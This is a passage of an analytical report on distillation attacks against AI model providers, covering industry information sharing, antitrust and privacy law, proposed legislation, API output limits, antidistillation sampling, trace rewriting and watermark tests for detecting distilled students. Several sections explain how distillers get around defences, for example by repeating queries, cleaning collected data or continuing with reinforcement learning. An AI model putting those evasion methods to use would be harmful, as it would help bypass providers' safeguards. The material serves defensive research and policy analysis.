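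The exchange is still limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had forced members to be cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Several American companies are helping one another detect distillation, so Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes this testimony, goes too far in claiming that American companies are not collaborating to stop it.

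The Forum's membership also has gaps. Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, isn't a member, and neither are any start-ups. CNAS wants the Forum to recruit more developers and let American routing services take part in its work on distillation.

CNAS also proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes computed from text or other data. The same text always gives the same hash, but the hash doesn't directly reveal the text. If two companies added matching hashes of suspicious prompts, they would learn that they might be seeing the same campaign without showing each other what customers had written. CNAS modeled the proposal on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist content so that each can remove copies quickly.

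Prompts are harder to match than copies of a video because distillers vary them, and changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash. CNAS therefore refers to "similar or matching hashes", which would require companies to hash only the fixed part of a template or use a method that gives similar texts similar hashes. Such methods could also produce more false matches with innocent prompts. A company could recover a short or predictable prompt by hashing guesses until one matched, so the database would still need access rules.

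When companies share evidence, one company's false alarm could cause an innocent customer to lose access to every major model. Each company should therefore check its own evidence before closing an account that matches the shared evidence, and customers need a way to appeal.

### Antitrust and privacy law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Sharing the technical signs of an attack is probably lawful in many cases, but a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like a boycott. The concern is reasonable, because a shared blocklist that catches a Chinese laboratory's false accounts could also exclude an American start-up that competes with the companies running the list.

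According to Just Security, in-house lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies without a lengthy review. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Companies can ask either agency for its view of a particular plan, but often wait months for an answer. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation, so clearer law might not produce as much sharing as its supporters expect.

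The Stored Communications Act raises a separate problem because it restricts providers from disclosing customers' communications and records. One exception permits disclosures that protect "the rights or property of the provider", but CNAS considers it unsettled whether this covers sharing across the industry. A disclosure by Anthropic fits the exception more easily if it helps Anthropic stop an attack than if it mainly helps Google.

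CNAS wants the DOJ and FTC to issue joint guidance on both laws, confirming that companies may share account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts, but not personal information about legitimate users. CNAS classes hashed prompts as "noncontent", but a court might disagree because companies compute the hashes from the prompts' content. Guidance also couldn't prevent customers from suing or states from bringing claims under their own laws.

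### The proposed safe harbour

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would give companies more protection from antitrust claims. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would let companies share information in good faith, including through the Forum, to prevent, investigate or mitigate certain AI security risks, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model.

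The protection is an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. Price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Companies would have to notify the DOJ before coordinating a delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law.

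The bill covers distillation only when China, Russia, North Korea or Iran is responsible and the conduct seriously threatens national security. But companies often need to compare evidence before they know who is responsible. The word "investigate" may protect them at that stage, though a company would find it harder to prove it qualified if the culprit turned out to be American. The sponsors' summaries don't mention the Stored Communications Act, so the privacy question would probably remain.

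An article in Just Security supports the bill and considers abuse of its protections highly unlikely. The article's authors helped shape the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which gave input to the sponsors. Google, which would benefit from the bill, has also endorsed it.

### Whether Congress renewed the cybersecurity law

The bill is modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The DOJ and FTC said in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, but companies remained uncertain until Congress put the protection into law. Under the 2015 law, specified sharing "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law, which gives companies firmer protection than a defence they must prove.

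A stopgap funding measure extended the law's protections from September 30 to December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The law had lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. In February 2026 Congress extended it retroactively to the end of September, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

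The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law through 2035. The Senate had not begun floor debate on its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has also held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns. On November 17, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the defence bill's future as uncertain.

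Even a ten-year renewal would leave it unclear whether the law protects companies that share evidence of distillation. The law covers cyber threats such as malware and network intrusions, but a distiller typically misuses a commercial service. CNAS thinks the signs of distillation don't clearly fall under the law, and Just Security says the law doesn't cover them. Companies that find stolen credentials or an intrusion may be able to share that evidence under the law, but they can't safely assume that it protects sharing a list of suspicious prompt templates.

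### Proposals for federal guidance

In memorandum NSTM-4, the White House promises to share information about distillers with companies, develop best practices and help companies coordinate. H.R. 8283 would create a voluntary channel for companies to send evidence to the Commerce Department, and would require guidance on detection. IAPS notes that the bill doesn't address the antitrust and privacy barriers between companies, or expressly allow Commerce to pass the evidence to other agencies. IAPS wants Congress to add to the bill a study of those barriers and a provision for confidential sharing within government.

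CNAS proposes that the National Security Agency tell companies who is behind anonymous credentials and which networks resellers use. The agency may be able to identify a buyer whom the provider sees only as a reseller's customer. But outsiders would find the attribution even harder to verify if the evidence were classified.

The most specific proposal for standards is the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced on October 22, 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing around open models. NIST would then work with industry to develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing attacks. Johnson lists Russia, China, Iran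 and North Korea as the countries of concern, while MeriTalk also includes Cuba.

These standards could help smaller developers that can't build their own detection teams. They could also require information missing from the companies' public accusations, such as measured false-alarm rates and a common scale of confidence for attribution. CNAS warns against describing detection methods in public guidance because distillers could then work around them. NIST could publish the testing and evidence requirements while companies share current indicators privately.

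NIST would have 180 days after enactment to begin working with companies, and would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them. The bill sets no deadline for developing them. If development took six months and NIST used all the time allowed for the other two steps, the standards would appear about two years after the bill became law.

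## Limiting what the API reveals

A provider can make its answers less useful for training without knowing which customers are distilling. It can return less information to everyone, or change the text it returns. The table lists the main options, starting with the one that withholds least.

| What the provider withholds | Training use this obstructs | Training uses this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
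| Token probabilities | Matching the teacher's distribution | Imitating its text, grading |
| The exact reasoning trace, with a summary shown | Copying the reasoning word for word | Learning from the summary and the answer, grading |
| The whole trace, with only the answer shown | Fine-tuning on the reasoning | Training on answers and code, grading |
| The original wording | Fine-tuning on the text, if the alteration works | Using correct final answers, grading |
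| The whole model | All of them, for customers without access | All of them, for customers with access |

### Probabilities and reasoning traces

Early APIs widely offered token probabilities, but many providers have since restricted them (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). Distillation was only part of the reason. In 2024 researchers used API queries to recover one layer of a production language model, which is closer to stealing weights than to imitating answers. Most people who use a model for chat or coding never look at the probabilities, so a provider probably loses few customers by withholding them.

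Reasoning traces are more valuable to a distiller. The Frontier Model Forum calls them a prime target because they reflect how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full trace, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI also summarises its models' reasoning. In *Extended thinking*, AWS tells customers who want full traces from Claude 4 models to contact their account team, so a provider can still show them to customers it trusts.

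To measure what such limits achieve, *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of changing a teacher's output. For each change, Jiang fine-tuned a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 answers from a larger Qwen model. The table shows some of the results on tests of competition mathematics and coding.

| Change to the teacher's output | Student's maths score | Student's coding score | Relative loss in the teacher's maths score |
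|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | None |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% |
| Reasoning steps removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% |

Removing the reasoning steps was the only change that substantially reduced the student model's performance, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that these changes have little effect on code because a working program already contains the reasoning behind it.

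The mathematics result may overstate the protection. Jiang describes deleting the steps after the teacher finished its solution. That shouldn't have changed the final answers, yet the teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. If the deletion damaged many final answers, the student may have done badly because it learned from bad data. Jiang had also switched off the teacher's separate thinking mode, so the deleted steps were part of the solution that a customer reads. A provider that hides only a separate trace harms its customers less but leaves the distiller with a worked solution.

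Summaries may protect even less. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test a student immediately after distillation, while a real laboratory would probably continue with reinforcement learning. When they added this step, students that learned from the information in summaries and answers did about as well as students that learned from full traces. The result held for summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

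Their other experiments suggest why. Distillation increased the number of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then taught it to solve them more reliably. The teacher's reasoning only had to be good enough to produce some early successes, which is broadly consistent with Beren's "cold start" argument. However, the students had at most 3 billion parameters and worked only on mathematics. A summary might reveal less about a long, difficult task than about a competition problem.

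### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Hiding a reasoning trace is harder when the model needs it again later. In a long task, a customer's software sends the conversation back to Claude at every turn. The conversation includes encrypted records of Claude's earlier reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking blocks. The customer can store and return these blocks but can't read them. Each block carries a signature that the API uses to verify that Claude wrote it, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*.

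In 2026 Anthropic added a check on the conversation around the block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now verifies that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools available to Claude, and the earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. If any of them has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can instead choose to have the API remove the affected blocks, in which case Claude continues without seeing its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says the change is meant to make distillation campaigns harder.

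On some models, Anthropic also ties each block to the account that created it. If an unlinked account sends the block back, the API silently removes it and processes the rest of the request. This protects private information when someone shares or leaks a transcript. It also makes transcripts from a banned account less useful to the account that replaces it.

| Model | Conversation check on accounts created from August 31, 2026 | Conversation check on older accounts | Blocks tied to an account |
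|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. Every older account can still use four of the six models without the conversation check. When the check covered only Fable 5.1, Anthropic's developer guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, said that later models would enforce it for all users, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do.

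The conversation check also applies to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It works there without anyone having to recognise a distillation campaign, which a search for suspicious traffic requires.

The check also causes problems for honest developers, many of whom edit conversations for ordinary reasons. If a coding assistant updates the current time in its system prompt at every turn, each update would invalidate all of Claude's earlier thinking blocks. The same can happen when software replaces old messages with a summary to save space, adds a reminder and later deletes it, or offers Claude a new tool halfway through a task. Even a link to a "latest screenshot" can fail the check if the image behind it changes.

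Anthropic provides replacements for most of these habits. Developers can add new instructions at the end of the conversation instead of rewriting the old ones, and let Anthropic's servers summarise old messages. Several of the replacements are still in beta, and developers have to find and rewrite the affected code. Removing the blocks is quicker, but Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't need to change anything. Developers who adapt get some benefit, because the API can process an unchanged conversation again more cheaply and quickly.

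The measure protects only the hidden reasoning, so distillers can still get working code, finished answers or grades. Anthropic's explanation gives no figure for how much distillation the measure has prevented.

### Altering the text

In their September advisory, the FBI, the NSA and CISA recommended that providers subtly alter responses when they suspect malicious distillation, MeriTalk reported. Researchers have been developing such alterations since at least 2025, aiming for text that is still useful to customers but trains a student model poorly.

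The best-known method comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It changes how the teacher chooses each token. Normally the teacher draws the next token from its own probabilities $q$, adjusted by the temperature $T$. Antidistillation sampling adds a term for the harm that each token would do to a student:

$$\Pr(y_j = k) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\log q(k \mid x, y_{<j}) + \lambda\,\Delta(k)\right)$$

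Here $k$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_{<j}$ is the text so far. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. When it is zero, the teacher generates text normally, and as it grows, the teacher increasingly picks harmful tokens over likely ones.

The provider doesn't know what student a distiller will train, so it estimates the harm on a small model of its own, the proxy student. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on a chosen set of problems, such as mathematics questions. The harm of a token is the increase in that loss after one small training step, of size $\eta$, on the token:

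$$\Delta(k) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<j})\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

Calculating this for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues therefore compute the gradient $g = \nabla\ell(\theta)$ once and save a second copy of the proxy, moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the problems. They then compare the two copies:

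$$\hat\Delta(k) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(k \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<j})}{\epsilon}$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the size of the move. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, imitating that token should push a student in the wrong direction. The estimate replaces $\Delta$ in the sampling formula, and rescaling it only changes the value of $\lambda$ that the provider needs.

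As an invented example, suppose the teacher could continue a proof with "so" (probability 0.6) or "thus" (0.4), and the estimated harm is 0 for "so" and 1 for "thus". If $T$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the probability of "thus" rises from 40% to about 64%. Both words are correct, so the reader loses nothing. But the formula would also make a wrong number likely if its estimated harm were large enough.

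In the experiments, the provider could reduce the student's accuracy to below its level without distillation while the teacher still scored 70%. Raising the temperature to make the teacher's text more random had the same effect only when the teacher's score fell to 20%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, which suggests that the provider doesn't have to guess the student's design exactly. Still, 70% is a severe drop for a teacher that normally scores about 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and few customers would accept so many extra mistakes.

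To avoid those mistakes, *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) changes the teacher's reasoning trace only after the teacher has finished it. A small model reduces the trace to an outline of its main steps and the links between them, and a program merges some of the steps. The teacher then turns the result back into deliberately dense prose that leaves out intermediate working, and the system attaches the original final answer.

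The table compares this method with antidistillation sampling and DOGe on GSM8K. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer so that the teacher's outputs mislead student models.

| Method | Teacher | Student: Llama-3.2-3B | Student: Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.7% | 66.3% | 74.2% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7% | 28.4% | 38.9% |
| DOGe | 91.8% | 61.9% | 72.8% |
| Answer-then-Edit | 90.7% | 19.0% | 11.2% |

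Answer-then-Edit harmed both student models most, and the teacher's accuracy couldn't fall because the method copies the final answer unchanged. A customer who needs only the answer loses little, but a pupil learning algebra or an engineer checking a calculation gets an explanation that the system has deliberately made harder to follow. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rate how natural the text was, and the rating fell by at most 6.2%, compared with 27% to 47% for antidistillation sampling. Natural-sounding text can still omit a step the reader needs.

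Answer-then-Edit also roughly doubles the processing time. Li and colleagues tested it only on students trained by supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the damage would remain after reinforcement learning.

Other methods have similar trade-offs. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces reduced a student's score on a broad knowledge test to about 10%, close to random guessing. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a method that changes the style of the text without compute-intensive optimisation, but acknowledges that any change to the final wording risks making it less natural. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should measure fluency and usability as well as the teacher's accuracy.

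A provider could limit the harm to customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects, as the agencies recommend. But even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent customers. A false alarm is more serious when the provider alters answers than when it closes the account, because the customer may rely on the subtly worse answers without realizing there is anything to appeal.

Changes to a model's behaviour are also hard to keep secret. The accused companies tried to determine whether providers had made any, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore looks for changes that a distiller would find hard to detect, though an honest customer would presumably find them hard to detect too.

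### Testing a defence against a realistic distiller

Most of these results assume a distiller who sends each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies the attacker, and they propose three things to state:

- the query budget $Q$, the total number of requests the distiller can make
- the data budget $D$, the number of different questions it has
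- the interface profile $P$, meaning what the API accepts, how the provider processes the output, and what it returns

The two budgets differ because good questions take a lot of work to write, while repeating one takes only another request. If $Q$ is larger than $D$, the distiller can ask some questions several times and keep the better answers.

Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 GSM8K questions. They considered only settings at which the teacher still scored at least 70%. Basic cleaning of the collected text, with no extra requests, raised the student's accuracy well above the originally reported level. With twice as many requests as questions, its accuracy almost fully recovered at the three weakest settings of the defence. When the researchers also allowed one optional input feature, which some providers offer and Anthropic has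 removed from recent models, accuracy nearly recovered at every setting they considered.

They also suggest a way to choose a realistic query budget. The more a defence lowers the teacher's accuracy, the more often honest customers have to ask again, so a test should allow the distiller at least as many requests as an honest customer would need. If each attempt succeeded independently 70% of the time, a customer would need an average of about 1.43 attempts per correct answer, so a distiller with 5,231 questions should get about 7,500 requests.

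Javaheri and colleagues propose also testing the student after further training. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. After reinforcement learning, a small student that had learned from the two milder versions performed almost as well as one that had learned from unaltered text. Only the strongest version did lasting harm to the student's performance. They note that Anthropic's own evaluations also stop before this further training.

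Anthropic's August 2026 risk report counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the student model on high-risk tasks such as cyber-offence. The 10,000-transcript threshold looks too high, because 1,000 selected examples were enough in the s1 experiment.

A provider considering one of these defences should therefore test it on its actual API, against a distiller that cleans its data and continues training, and repeat the test whenever the API changes. Regulators should be equally careful about accepting an altered-output defence as proof of compliance, because a defence that passes only the easiest test could discourage a provider from looking for a better one.

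### Where only withholding the model works

Jiang describes the problem as a dual-use dilemma, in which any output that helps a customer also helps a distiller. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. A distiller who wants to improve a model's theorem-proving can send the same request, and removing a step would make the proof less useful to both of them.

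Hiding the reasoning trace doesn't prevent distillation, because the provider must still return a correct final answer. A developer can fine-tune on that answer, or use it to check its student model's attempts during RLVR. Using the frontier model to grade the student's outputs is even harder to block, because a score contains no reasoning or style that the provider could hide or alter.

An API can hide even less of the model's output in agentic coding, because the customer's computer needs the exact text of each command and edit to carry it out. Agentic coding was the main target of the two largest campaigns Anthropic has disclosed, which it attributes to MiniMax and Alibaba. The available limits on output are therefore weakest for the skill that the accused laboratories apparently wanted most.

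A provider can refuse to answer any questions on some subjects. Javaheri and colleagues consider this sensible for dangerous skills, and cite Anthropic's report that safeguards blocking cybersecurity questions on Claude Fable 5 had stopped a rival's attempt to distil the model's cyber skills. Refusal costs little revenue where few customers need the skill. It can help prevent misuse, but it does little to preserve a national lead in ordinary software engineering, because a provider that refused software questions would lose most of its business.

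The remaining option is to restrict a whole model to trusted customers. Governments can order this, but developers have often chosen it themselves. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic sells Fable 5 widely with more requests blocked and offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. OpenAI similarly gave approved testers access to GPT-6 Astra before the public.

Limiting access to trusted customers obstructs every kind of distillation, including grading, by anyone without access. The protection depends on those customers securing their accounts and not reselling access. A developer that keeps a model from general sale for six months can prevent most distillation during that time, but it gives up six months of ordinary sales, and its customers may buy from a competitor that didn't wait.

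## Proving that a released model was trained on another model's outputs

A provider's account records can show that someone collected its model's answers, but not that a laboratory trained on them. Evidence of training has to come from the laboratory's own records or from the model it releases. Outsiders almost never see the laboratory's records, so investigators examine the released model.

An investigator who has a model's weights can feed the model any text and read the probability it assigns to each token, while one who has only API access usually sees just the written answers. The accused Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can test those more thoroughly than most American models.

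### Names, style and shared errors

The simplest clue is that a model identifies itself by another model's name. This is weak evidence, because the web contains many chats in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT or Claude, and a model trained on them may repeat the name. The company offering the model may also have forwarded the question to the other model and returned its answer, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing with requests from users of the Kimi chatbot. An investigator can rule out forwarding by downloading the model's weights and running them independently.

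A similar style is also weak evidence, because models from different companies share many habits. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) notes that AI models in general seem to often use the construction "this isn't X, it's Y".

Rare errors are more distinctive. If two models give the same wrong birthplace for an obscure composer, it probably isn't a coincidence, though both may have learned it from one mistaken web page. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, deliberately create such errors by adding passages about an invented entity to training data. They then test whether a model can state the entity's attributes. The method suits publishers who want to trace their documents, but an AI provider could hardly put invented facts into answers that customers rely on.

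| Evidence | Main innocent explanation | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls itself by another model's name | Published chats in the training data, or a relayed request | The same result from downloaded weights, far more often than in comparable models |
| Similar wording and format | Habits common to many models | Similarity to one teacher but not to its competitors |
| Shared rare errors | A common source on the web | Errors that appear nowhere on the web |
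| A statistical watermark | Marked text that other people published | A key used only for suspected accounts |

### How a student inherits a watermark

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that someone with a secret key can detect. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that training on watermarked text leaves a trace in the student model, which they call radioactivity. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, published the year before, had trained students to reproduce a watermark on purpose, while Sander and colleagues focused on cases where a developer's model picks one up by accident.

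Their main experiment used a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the teacher writes each token, a program combines the secret key with the previous $k$ tokens and uses the result to select a "green list" from the vocabulary. It then raises the score of every green token:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i + \delta g_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j + \delta g_j)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the teacher's original score for token $i$, $g_i$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the strength of the bias. Sander and colleagues made a quarter of the vocabulary green and set $\delta$ to 3. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 25% before the bias, it raises that to 87%.

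The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so readers don't notice the text favouring particular words. But the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list. A student trained on enough of this text learns to prefer the green tokens, because fine-tuning teaches it to predict what the teacher wrote. It doesn't learn the key, so it has no such preference after token combinations absent from its training data.

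An investigator who holds the key can test for the preference as follows:

1. Collect the suspect model's answers to prompts like those the laboratory probably used.
2. Keep only the positions where the preceding tokens also occur in the teacher's watermarked text.
3. Count each combination of preceding and next tokens once, and leave out combinations that the suspect could have copied from the prompt.
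4. Recompute the green list at each remaining position and count the green tokens.
5. Calculate how likely a count at least that high would be if the suspect had never trained on the watermarked text.

The result of the last step is the p-value. If $N$ tokens remain, $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary, and $s$ tokens are green, then

$$p = \sum_{i=s}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\gamma^i(1-\gamma)^{N-i}$$

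Suppose 2,650 of 10,000 tokens are green when chance would give about 2,500. The p-value is about 0.0003. In 1,000 tokens, a green share of 26.5% or more would occur by chance about one time in seven, so these tests need far more text than a few suspicious answers.

The third step prevents false accusations. Sander and colleagues used an API to test models that had not been trained on the other model's outputs. When they didn't fully remove repeats, the average p-value was below $10^{-30}$. When they did, the p-values were as expected for such models.

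A p-value of 0.001 means that a valid test would give a result this strong for about one innocent model in a thousand, not that the laboratory is 99.9% likely to be guilty. An investigator who tries many keys, subjects or models must correct for the number of attempts.

### What the tests can detect

Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-1 model on 100,000 instructions and answers from a Llama-2 model. With access to the student's weights, they obtained a p-value below $10^{-5}$ when 5% of the data carried the watermark. Through an API, they needed about 10%. If the provider had kept the exact answers it sold to the suspect, 1% was enough through an API. That gives providers a reason to preserve the outputs of accounts they close for distillation, where their privacy commitments allow it.

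Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text for Claude, a newer and subtler kind of watermark that doesn't raise the overall probability of any word. When several words would do, the model normally picks one at random. With the watermark, the key and the preceding words determine the pick instead of a random number.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test for students trained on such text. They generate teacher text under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. For each key, they calculate how a small separate model's weights would have to change to make that text more likely. They do the same for the suspect's answers, remove the changes that ordinary models also produce, and measure which key's text the suspect resembles most. If $S(k)$ is the similarity for key $k$, $k^*$ is the real key, and there are $M$ decoys,

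$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys with } S(k_j) \ge S(k^*)}{M+1}$$

A model that was not trained on the other model's outputs is no more likely to resemble the real key than any one of the decoys. If the real key ranks above all 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.001.

The researchers trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on one teacher model's mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Sander and colleagues' API test, applied to the same answers, detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had learned little mathematics from the teacher.

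The table shows how other conditions affected the new test at a 1% false-positive rate. The results come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Condition | Preceding tokens used | Students detected |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the student | 1 | 100% |
| Student compressed to 8-bit numbers | 1 | 100% |
| Further fine-tuning on unmarked multilingual mathematics | 1 | 16% |
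| Further fine-tuning on unmarked general reasoning | 1 | 1% |
| Investigator tests coding instead of mathematics | 1 | 5% |
| At least 75% of the training examples watermarked | 3 | Over 90% |
| At most 10% of the training examples watermarked | 3 | About 1% |

A detection rate of 1% is no better than chance here. Reinforcement learning after distillation weakened the test much less than further fine-tuning did, but a frontier laboratory normally does both and mixes many sources of data. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory did not distill. With the weights and the distiller's training examples, the researchers could still find the watermark in most of the student models that had undergone further fine-tuning, but an outside investigator would rarely have those examples.

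Paraphrasing also weakens the trace. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. It says the watermark barely affects code, where changing a token could break the program. Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* notes that the European Commission's guidelines exempt source code from the EU's marking rules. The best-developed test is therefore least useful for agentic coding, the main target of the largest campaigns Anthropic has reported.

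Watermarking is one way to fingerprint a model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines fingerprinting as testing whether a suspect model was derived from another, either by modifying its weights or by distilling its outputs. An investigator has to distinguish between these methods, since two models can resemble each other just because both began as the same open-weight model.

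*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adjusts a teacher model's token scores so that a student model trained on its text carries a detectable mark. The test's p-value sets a theoretical upper limit on the false-positive rate, which the researchers checked on 100 students trained on unmarked text. Even zero false alarms among 100 students would show only that the rate was below about 3%, with 95% confidence. A claimed false-positive rate of one in a thousand therefore depends mainly on the mathematics, and a court or agency should have someone independent check the assumptions behind it.

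Even a perfect test can't show how the original model's outputs reached the laboratory. Someone may have published them, or the laboratory may have bought them from a data vendor or trained on the outputs of a third model that had itself been trained on them. This problem will grow as more watermarked Claude text appears online. A provider could reduce it by using a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects, since text marked with that key would rarely appear elsewhere. Claude's present watermark carries no information about customers, so Anthropic would have to add such a key.

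### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's accusations concern how DeepSeek employees collected outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI hasn't published a test showing that R1's training data included those outputs.

In the 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 and its published review file, DeepSeek's researchers denied using reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3, R1's base model, contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said they had not included these answers intentionally.

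These accounts are compatible. DeepSeek employees could have collected OpenAI's outputs for evaluation, for another model, or for an experiment that never contributed to R1. The denial about reasoning examples doesn't cover every other use of a teacher model, such as grading or data cleaning. Because the researchers admit that V3's training data included OpenAI's answers from the web, a similar style or a model that misidentifies itself can't show whether DeepSeek trained R1 on outputs it collected from OpenAI.

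One version of R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, which supports DeepSeek's account of where R1's reasoning came from. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, similarly attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. Neither point rules out the presence of OpenAI's text in R1's fine-tuning data. Peer review doesn't rule it out either, because reviewers can question a description of training data without inspecting the data.

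R1's weights are public, but OpenAI has not said that the text DeepSeek could have collected was watermarked. Without a watermark, outsiders probably can't tell from the model alone whether it was trained on OpenAI's outputs.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot presented K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. Users raised suspicion almost immediately by sharing a screenshot in which it called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A repeated result is better evidence than a screenshot. It suggests that Claude's text was in the training data, but it does not show which Claude model wrote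 that text or how Moonshot got it.

On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. He didn't identify the watermarks or publish a test for them. They probably weren't Claude's current watermark, which Anthropic announced in August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the first models to support it, and both are newer than K3. In mid-August OpenAI listed no watermark for text, while Google said it marked text from the Gemini app and website. Bessent may have meant Google's mark, an undisclosed one, or just recognisable phrases.

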